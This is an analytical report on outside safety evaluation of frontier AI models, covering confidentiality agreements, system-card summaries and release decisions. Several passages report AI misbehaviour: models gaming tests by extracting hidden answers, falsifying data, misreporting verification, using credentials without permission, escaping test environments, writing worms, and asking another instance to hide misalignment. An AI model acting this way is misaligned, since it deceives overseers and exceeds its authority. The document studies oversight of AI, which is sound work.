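METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and very reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental leaks. An outsider may not know which details are secret, and a competitor could use a harmless-looking figure in a table to work out how large a model is or when the next one is due.

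METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what an evaluator can gain from a promise of secrecy. METR wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might build over the next six months could be dangerous, so it extrapolated the trend in time horizons. It had to guess how long OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house before the release, and chose 60 days. Its pessimistic estimate, the 97.5th percentile of its projections, was a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

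Other reasonable methods produced different results, but METR thought most of them would stay below 20 hours. It used 20 hours as its upper limit and judged that even a horizon that long was too short for a model to automate AI research or replicate outside human control. After METR chose the 60 days, OpenAI gave it confidential information on the same point, which made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit.

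Readers know that OpenAI gave METR confidential information, but not what it was, and have to trust METR's account of what it implied. Without an NDA, though, OpenAI would probably not have shared the information, and METR would have had to rely on its own guess. How good the arrangement is for the public depends on how much readers trust METR, since the information made the report more useful to those who do but gave almost nothing to a sceptic who wants to check the argument.

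Developers also have legal reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that documents such as board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them with an evaluator. OpenAI's contract excerpts allow an assessor to disclose what a law or court order requires, but the assessor must make reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

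Evaluators have their own reasons to withhold information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute post summarised by UK AISI, argues that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold content that others could misuse, such as material on chemical or biological hazards and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test.

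### How an unused right can affect a report

METR's assurance that it changed no conclusion covers what happened after OpenAI read the draft, but is weaker evidence of how METR wrote it. Authors who know that a company's lawyers and communications staff will read their work may choose milder words or leave out a point that would take a long time to clear, especially when the launch is a few days away. They may do this without any request from the company and without noticing it themselves.

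Developers also control evaluators' access to future models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could put their access at risk. A developer could therefore influence what evaluators write even if it approves every report it receives.

It is hard to tell how large this effect is. METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company involvement, but those reports are not a fair comparison because the models were different and METR had less information about them. A difference in tone could therefore have several causes. The notes on independence are at least some evidence that METR is willing to write things a developer might dislike. This would presumably be easier for an evaluator with less to lose by displeasing one.

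### How METR keeps secrets

METR has its own obligations under these agreements, and often holds confidential information from competing companies at the same time. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's output, and they use a private copy of METR's analysis code.

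New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a model's name in a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, or a bet on a public prediction market. It also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because outsiders could then work out by elimination which models it can access.

This last rule makes sense for protecting secrets, but it makes METR's silence harder to interpret. When a developer releases a model without a METR report, METR may have had no access, too little time or no permission to publish, and its staff would normally avoid saying which.

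The policy also limits what METR staff may say about AI companies. Staff can compare published results, or point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But METR asks them not to claim, outside official communications, that no company has a model that is close to being able to do a given task, because a listener could take this as a hint about unreleased models.

### Two security incidents

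On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that year. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

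METR did not notice sooner that the key had been stolen, partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of credits and produce many odd error messages. It was also not paying for the credits, so it had no bill on which to notice the problem. The stolen key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive ones.

The May incident came closer to the information that NDAs protect. Attackers who seemed to be after money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made one of its databases queryable through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly added some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it.

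The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR and its outside security consultants found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private. METR had taken the vulnerable service offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added spending alerts to API keys where it could. After the March incident, it also expanded its policy on putting METR credentials or data on outside machines and set up a formal security review for apps that researchers make public. Before the two incidents, METR held a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time, but both incidents involved everyday mistakes by staff. A developer could reasonably cite the May incident as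 a reason to keep its most sensitive material on its own premises.

METR showed even its account of its own failings to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing it, and made minor wording changes after their feedback. The companies had a legitimate interest, because the incidents involved access they had provided.

### What METR wants developers to publish

Evaluators need less access to confidential information if developers publish more. METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) identifies areas where developers should be more open and lists specific technical questions they could answer.

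METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists five key assumptions behind its risk assessment and summarizes what OpenAI told METR about each. OpenAI stated, for example, that the abilities METR had measured were in line with the growth in training compute, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. For four of the assumptions, readers can see roughly what OpenAI claimed and could hold the company to account if a claim turned out to be false. For the fifth, which concerned the 20-hour limit, METR could say only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

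METR has since asked for evidence on harder questions. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share evidence in three areas. The first is alignment, including what can be learned from a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing signs of worse problems. The second is control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The third is how much automation is speeding up the company's progress in AI capabilities.

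Outsiders can learn very little about any of this from a released model, so an evaluator's conclusions would depend heavily on non-public information. The developer could block those conclusions under terms like those for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developer published the underlying facts, METR could draw its own conclusions from them without asking for approval. But some of those facts would help competitors or attackers, so an evaluator would still need a confidentiality agreement to see them.

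## How outside results appear in system cards

An evaluator writes its own report, but the developer decides what the system card contains. For some models, the card is the main public account of the outside testing. Some cards give several paragraphs of results, while others give a sentence or only mention that outsiders tested the model.

### Where outside testing sits in a card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. All the outside evaluations appear in the ninth chapter, which covers the dangers that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The biology section describes seven of OpenAI's own tests before SecureBio's evaluation. The cybersecurity section ends with Irregular's evaluation, and the section on AI self-improvement describes five of OpenAI's tests before METR's evaluation. Apollo's evaluation follows under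 a separate heading on sandbagging.

Anthropic arranged its card for Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. The part on autonomy starts on page 33 with the company's own analysis, which includes task scores, a staff survey and the trend in capabilities. External testing starts on page 44, and the conclusion on page 46.

Readers have usually seen the developer's conclusions before they reach the outside results. OpenAI states in the introduction to its GPT-5.6 card that none of the three models reaches its "High" threshold for self-improvement. In the overview of its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI makes seven main points about safety without naming an outside evaluator.

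### From full accounts to bare mentions

The most detailed accounts read as if the evaluator had written them. The Astra card has two sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In one set of tests, Astra worked on a difficult simulated cybersecurity exercise and seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. This fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

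The account then explains that these figures are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute did not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour. The other section, on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, lists work the institute could not finish and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. The card names no author for either section, but a developer summarising the institute's work would probably not add so many reservations unprompted.

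A summary can also include the evaluator's main caveat. OpenAI reports that in one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was about 200 times lower. But OpenAI adds that Apollo had only three days for testing, with good access to the model's reasoning for two of them, and that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

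Some developers report only that outside results agree with their own conclusions. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model is well below its human engineers at AI research and development, and that its capabilities follow the expected trend. It adds that METR's external testing "was consistent with this conclusion". This statement does not describe what METR did.

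The least informative way to report outside testing is to mention only that it happened. OpenAI writes that "external testers" helped look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, but it does not say what they found or name them, either there or in its long section on safeguards. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some of this, since describing a gap could help an attacker. But it could have given the testers' names, the length of the testing or the number of gaps found without much risk.

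### METR's report and OpenAI's summary

METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the same day OpenAI released its preview card. The card links to the report and labels what follows as OpenAI's own summary. Two of the summary's six sentences give OpenAI's explanation of the results rather than METR's findings.

| Point | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Final checkpoint, railfree version, raw chain of thought, setup guide, questionnaire answers | Not mentioned |
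| Rate of cheating | Higher than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program | "Unusually high" |
| Examples of cheating | Two | None |
| 50% time horizon | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating | No figures |
| Reliability of the measurement | Not robust | Not robust |
| Comparison with the best existing models | Not significantly better at software and research tasks | Not mentioned |
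| Full automation of AI research | METR does not believe the model would enable it | Same |
| OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement | Below "Critical" | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's ability to notice worse behaviour | Reassuring now, but future models may learn to evade detection | Not mentioned |
| Independence | OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text, so readers should not treat it as robust oversight | Not mentioned |

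The summary accurately reports METR's main conclusion and its doubts about the measurement. OpenAI had a reasonable case for leaving out the three estimates, because METR did not trust any of them. But readers told only that the measurement was not robust would be unlikely to guess that the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

They would also have little idea what the cheating looked like. In one of METR's examples, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. OpenAI suggests that training the model to follow instructions and persist may have led it to keep going in ways the test did not allow. OpenAI knows far more about that training than METR does, so its explanation deserves some weight. METR said the prompts in its own agent program and the exact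 wording of its tasks may also have had an influence, but the summary leaves this out.

The two documents also give different reasons for the main conclusion. METR based its judgement of the model's capabilities on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. According to the summary, METR considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI". In METR's report, the incidents mainly concern how the model behaves and whether OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. The summary therefore adds evidence that METR used for a different question and omits the trend, the part of the argument that did not depend on OpenAI.

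The summary also omits the threshold METR used. OpenAI classified GPT-5.6 Sol as below "High" for self-improvement, while METR said only that the model was below "Critical", a higher bar. Because the summary follows the tests OpenAI used for its classification, readers could easily assume that METR had confirmed that classification. METR may well have agreed, but it did not say so in its report.

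Along with unflattering findings, OpenAI left out METR's view that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, and METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring and its openness about incidents. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work reports that the railfree version found a known but inconvenient way past DNA-screening software. SecureBio's own report explains that the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright, but the summary omits this, which makes the product look more dangerous than it was.

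Brevity probably explains most of these choices, but the summary leaves out nearly everything that would help readers decide how much to trust METR's conclusion, including its access and its note on independence. It also omits a worrying detail from METR's account of the incidents, that the model had tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI describes three internal incidents, in which the model deleted the wrong virtual machines, claimed to have verified an equation when it had not, and used credentials without permission. None involves one instance asking another to hide something.

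### METR in Anthropic's cards

METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, mainly for its ability to automate AI research. The third-party reference page *METR* summarises the findings. METR gave the model an unpublished machine learning task with five key insights to rediscover. Mythos Preview found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement Mythos Preview's four insights.

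Using unpublished work makes it unlikely that a model remembered the answers from its training data. The task also resembles real research more closely than fixing a known bug does, because the model has to decide which ideas are worth trying. But five insights from one project are a very small sample. If the two models were equally good and the insights equally hard and independent, Mythos Preview would still have led by at least this much about one time in six. METR's estimate of several days applies to work the model completed on a single task, so it is not a 50% time horizon.

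METR also found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These observations are arguably more useful than the score. A researcher who finds four good ideas but cannot tell them from bad ones still needs someone to check the work, and a score of four out of five would not show that.

By contrast, Anthropic's sentence about METR in the Fable 5 card gives no score and no weaknesses. Anthropic uses almost the same wording for Claude Fable 5.1, saying that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". In that assessment, Anthropic judges that the risk from automated AI research is low, that the model is well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research inside the company is in line with current trends.

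METR could have tested the second claim by giving the model research tasks, but it could hardly have tested the third. It is unclear from the sentence which of these claims METR examined. Findings can also be consistent with a conclusion without supporting it much. If METR had run one easy test and the model had failed, that result would have been consistent with low risk, but also with several more worrying possibilities.

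Readers cannot resolve this by consulting METR's own reports for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, because its list of partnership evaluations includes none for those models. They can for Claude Opus 5.5, because METR published its own report on the day of release. METR called that evaluation preliminary, and a phrase like "consistent with" does not convey that kind of limit.

### Comparing recent accounts

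The table compares what recent OpenAI and Anthropic cards state about individual evaluators. The Anthropic rows cover only the sentences on METR quoted above. "No" in the last column means the account does not refer readers to a report by the evaluator, although one may exist.

| Model and evaluator | Access stated | Days stated | Results in figures | Evaluator's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | No | No | No | Yes, linked |
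| GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio | Two checkpoints and a railfree version, biology filters off | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo | No | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo | Near-final version, with visible chain of thought for part of the time | 3 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints, plus two versions with safeguards | No | Yes | No |
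| Claude Fable 5, METR | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, METR | No | No | No | No |

Only one of the eight accounts states how long the evaluator had to test the model. OpenAI had given the dates of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so it could have done the same for the later models. Five of the eight accounts include scores, but a low score means little unless readers know how much access and time the evaluator had.

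Each of these four cards reports work by at least one nonprofit, either METR or SecureBio, but a card that includes nonprofits can still rely on other organisations for some of the most serious risks. The outside tests in OpenAI's section on Astra's alignment come only from the UK institute, which is part of a government, and Apollo, which is now a company. Irregular, also a company, did the outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities.

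Meta's report on Muse Spark included Apollo's unflattering findings alongside Meta's own analysis of evaluation awareness, so readers could see what each organization had examined.

Even exact figures can mislead if readers compare them across cards. ReproBAIT, a SecureBio test, measures whether an agent can reproduce biological AI models from published papers. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra's helpful-only version scored 83% on six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In June, it had reported 85% for the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, probably on a different set of tasks. A reader who compared Astra's score with the June figure would see a slight decline instead of a 14-percentage-point improvement.

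Refusals cause a similar problem within the Astra card. OpenAI ran a set of SecureBio's virology questions and reported 55.8%, or 63.1% if it counted every refusal as correct. SecureBio reported 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out questions the model refused. If OpenAI had also left out refusals, its result would have been about 60%. None of these methods is wrong, but only the one that counts refusals as correct gives a cautious upper limit on what the model knows.

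An evaluator's access can also affect the comparisons in a system card. In the Astra card, Apollo compared how often Astra and GPT-5.5 voiced awareness of being tested, because it had no access to the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had reported GPT-5.6 Sol's rate about ten weeks earlier, so it had presumably lost access since then. If developers let evaluators keep access to older models, system cards could compare each new model with its immediate predecessor.

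### What a card cannot show

A system card normally names the evaluators who tested the model, but not those who declined or were never asked. The public did learn that Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but a developer can easily leave out such a case. Outsiders cannot always find out from the evaluator either, since METR, for example, tells its staff not to confirm that it lacks access to a model.

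Readers also cannot see which tests an evaluator would have run with more time, or which results the developer chose not to summarise. Some gaps are visible in the card itself. In the GPT-5.6 card, all four named outside evaluators tested Sol, but their results do not include the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI treats all three as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI argues that because Sol did not reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the less capable Terra and Luna did not either. That is reasonable if the smaller models are weaker at every relevant task. They usually were, but on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge, Terra scored highest of the three once OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI thought models might have become too good for this test to separate them, so the lead may be noise. An outside test of Terra could have helped settle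 the question.

Problems that the developer fixes before release are especially hard to see. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, the developer fixes the safeguard, and the system card describes only the fixed version. Users are safer, but readers do not learn that the developer's own testing missed the problem, which would help them judge that testing. They also cannot tell whether the fix addressed the underlying weakness or only the example the evaluator reported.

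The GPT-5.6 card shows how a developer can report a problem and its fix. OpenAI's own automated search found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards for many different requests. According to the card, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The card gives no similar before-and-after figures for anything that the four named evaluators found. They may have found nothing that needed fixing, or OpenAI may have fixed problems they found without saying so.

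Cards can also change after publication. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart from the part on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, to reduce confusion. Later in September it corrected some health scores. A change log at the top of the card records these edits, but people who used the card in the first few days to decide whether to trust the model saw a version with fewer caveats.

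## How outside results bear on the release decision

The company that trained a model decides whether to release it, and outside evaluators supply some of the evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which determines whether that much risk is acceptable. METR, Apollo and SecureBio contribute to the analysis, but developers alone decide whether the risk is acceptable.

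### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's procedure is among the better documented. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of capability, such as "High" and "Critical", for the dangers it tracks. Staff test a new model and present the results in a Capabilities Report, then describe the protections it needs in a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses these reports to judge which level the model has reached and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The leadership decides, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it. This outline comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which compared the published frameworks of twelve developers.

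OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers outside results before making its recommendation, as one input among several. An evaluator may influence what the group reads, but the group weighs that material against OpenAI's own tests, and the leadership then considers the group's advice alongside all other considerations.

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received similar reports and decided whether to release a model. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment.

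Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it explains in periodic risk reports why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The thresholds remain, but they leave more to judgement. In version 3.4 (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if Anthropic determines that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

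An outside evaluator can test a model for the first condition but hardly for the second. Such judgements are difficult even for Anthropic (2026), which wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold, for fully automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Who makes the judgement matters more when the question can no longer be decided by measurement.

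Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It recommends this for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

### The clauses on outside evaluation

All three leading developers mention outside evaluation in their frameworks. The table shows the wording Charnock and colleagues collected and the scores Stelling and colleagues gave each company for letting third parties replicate its evaluations.

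| Company | Wording | Score for replication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate" | 50% |
| OpenAI | "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models" | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessments incorporate "external evaluations", "as appropriate" | 10% |

OpenAI's wording is the firmest of the three, because "will work" is a promise once its conditions are met. But OpenAI decides whether they are met. A company in a hurry could decide that a three-week evaluation was not feasible, and no outsider could show that it had broken its promise. Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide for themselves what is appropriate.

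None of these clauses specifies which models outsiders will test, how much time or access they will get, or whether they may publish their findings. The clauses also do not commit the developer to any action if an outside evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could receive an alarming report and release the model anyway without violating its clause, though it might violate another part of its framework.

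On the scale that Stelling and colleagues used, 50% means that a framework addresses a practice moderately well but with important gaps, 25% means that it covers the practice partially and with few details, and 10% means that it only acknowledges the practice. On replication, OpenAI and Amazon scored 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10%; and G42, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero. All twelve developers scored zero on a related measure, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

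These scores apply to the documents, not to what the companies do. OpenAI has worked with outside evaluators on many models despite its low score, and Anthropic's 50% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. A firm promise would not guarantee good practice either. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Still, a vague clause lets a developer reduce or end outside testing without having to admit that it changed its policy.

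### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The best-known case of an outside evaluator objecting to a model involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it publicly or internally because it schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it achieve its goal. In Apollo's tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

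Anthropic had seen a related problem in its own tests of early snapshots, which followed harmful instructions in the system prompt too readily. The company said it had since mitigated the problem, and it released a later version of the model.

Anthropic did not release the version Apollo objected to. But developers rarely intend to release an early snapshot, and Anthropic already knew about the flaw it blamed for much of the behaviour, so it is hard to say how much Apollo's advice changed. It may have made the problem more urgent, or Anthropic may have fixed it on the same schedule anyway. Apollo's findings in the system card cover only the early snapshot, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked.

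Apollo's advice on deployment is still unusual, because most outside evaluators report what they measured and leave the conclusion to the developer. It was also unusual in covering use inside the company, which can begin long before a public release. Anthropic published the advice, although it could probably have described the findings in milder terms.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments

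The gpt-oss case is better documented because both sides published what the outsiders recommended and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with weights that anyone could download and retrain. A company can later withdraw a hosted model or add a filter to it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. OpenAI therefore wanted to know before the release how dangerous a malicious user could make the model.

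*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it on hacking challenges and on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. OpenAI also rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

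METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed this method. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and an hour to question its authors. They also saw results from a trial run of the method on another model, o4-mini. The reviewers could comment before OpenAI completed its experiments on gpt-oss.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight:

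| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests and benchmarks | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, one more than the table shows. METR does not explain the difference, which may arise because it counted one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed. Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers labelled urgent.

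Several of the changes concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR thought a model's classification as "High" might therefore depend heavily on this test. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss badly for it, a low score would have shown only that the training was poor.

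In response to the reviewers, OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. It also corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and built a second test from laboratory procedures that were not available online. After these changes, every model still scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. The review had given gpt-oss a better chance of reaching a worrying score, so OpenAI's conclusion had stronger support when the model fell short.

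OpenAI explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal it could not get elsewhere, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. This answer is reasonable, but it shows how the release limited the review. OpenAI had told METR that a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. A reviewer who thought the question needed three months of laboratory work could not have officially recommended it.

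### The threshold that METR could not see

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI answered that it used a holistic process based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR asked again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed.

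METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately without knowing which results would have changed the release decision. The omission is more serious than a missing benchmark because METR could not have noticed if OpenAI had moved a threshold after seeing the results. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but outside reviewers are normally expected to rule this out.

In its draft, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with the earlier version to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI regards the content of such earlier versions as confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it, which left readers with less evidence on this point. METR says the edit was material but did not change its conclusions.

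OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity even after the malicious training. METR neither endorsed nor opposed the release, since OpenAI had not asked it to judge the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI also had not asked METR about better-resourced users, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively and then publish the result for others to build on.

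SecureBio tested the retrained model and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open-weight model in its comparison, but worse than o3. That result might have counted against the release, because OpenAI was also considering whether gpt-oss would make openly available models significantly more dangerous. But two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the process. OpenAI ran its own comparison with them and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

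The new comparison was fair, and the old one was probably too harsh on gpt-oss, since SecureBio had compared a retrained gpt-oss with a model that had not been retrained. However, the final evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, not SecureBio's. The outcome also depended on what competitors had released in the previous weeks, so a model could pass such a comparison because the alternatives had become more dangerous.

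### Late results and agreement

Most outside evaluations have a less visible effect on the release decision than the gpt-oss review did. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch, and it published its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the models came out. The developers may have known the results earlier, but by the last week a company has usually told customers and staff to expect the product. A serious finding that could have changed the release plan two months earlier may not be strong enough to overturn it that late.

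METR reached reassuring conclusions in all three cases. Such agreement between an evaluator and a developer has several possible explanations, and the published documents look much the same under each. The model may be safe enough to release, in which case any honest evaluator would have agreed. The evaluator may have lacked the time or access to find a problem. Or the developer may have decided in advance to release the model whatever the evaluator found.

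The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. OpenAI published the finding in Astra's system card and released the model. The institute is a government body, not a nonprofit, but the case shows that an unwelcome finding, even from a well-resourced evaluator, does not necessarily delay a launch. Clearer instructions had almost eliminated the behaviour, so OpenAI may reasonably have thought the problem manageable.

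### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI did hold back a model. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope the company had authorised.

The case is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons, but the findings behind that decision reportedly came from OpenAI's own staff. In early November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no evaluation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders might have tested the model without publishing anything, so they may still have had a part in the decision.

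It is unsurprising that internal tests had this effect, because OpenAI's staff can test a model throughout training, observe it in the company's own systems and report a problem to the leadership without first negotiating what they may disclose. They also do not have to persuade the company that their test was realistic, or at least they can rerun it until everyone is satisfied. An outside evaluator who receives a nearly finished model for two weeks will often find a problem only after the developer's staff have, if at all.

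Outside researchers may also have indirectly influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. After that, releasing another model that exceeded its authority would have been harder to defend. However, no public evidence connects their investigation to the decision.

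There appears to be no public case of a nonprofit's finding stopping a model's release. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 comes closest, but it concerned an early version, and Anthropic released the finished model. Such a case could have gone unreported, because an evaluator's results for an unreleased model may stay confidential and a company has little reason to announce a product it has abandoned. But a developer that had stopped a release on an outsider's advice could have publicized this to show that its safety process worked.

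### Influence without a veto

An evaluator can affect a release decision without being able to block it. METR and the other reviewers of gpt-oss changed the training data, the tests and the reporting that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on. These improvements can last beyond one release, since a company can use a better biology test on its next model. Outside findings can also guide safeguards. For example, the blind spots that SecureBio found in GPT-5.5's guardrails are more useful to filter designers than an overall score.

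Publishing an evaluator's findings can also damage the developer's reputation. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, TechCrunch put Apollo's advice against releasing an early version in a headline. A developer that expects such coverage has a reason to fix problems before launch, and perhaps before the evaluator finds them. But it also has a reason to invite evaluators less likely to object, or to give them an early version whose faults it can later say it has fixed.

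The main objection to outside testing without a veto is that it lends credibility to decisions the developer has already made. A reader who sees METR's name in a system card may assume that METR approved the release. With gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI wrote that it had engaged outside experts to "review and validate" its method, while METR described a deliberately narrow review that did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI's statement concerned only the method, but many readers would take "validate" as a broader endorsement.

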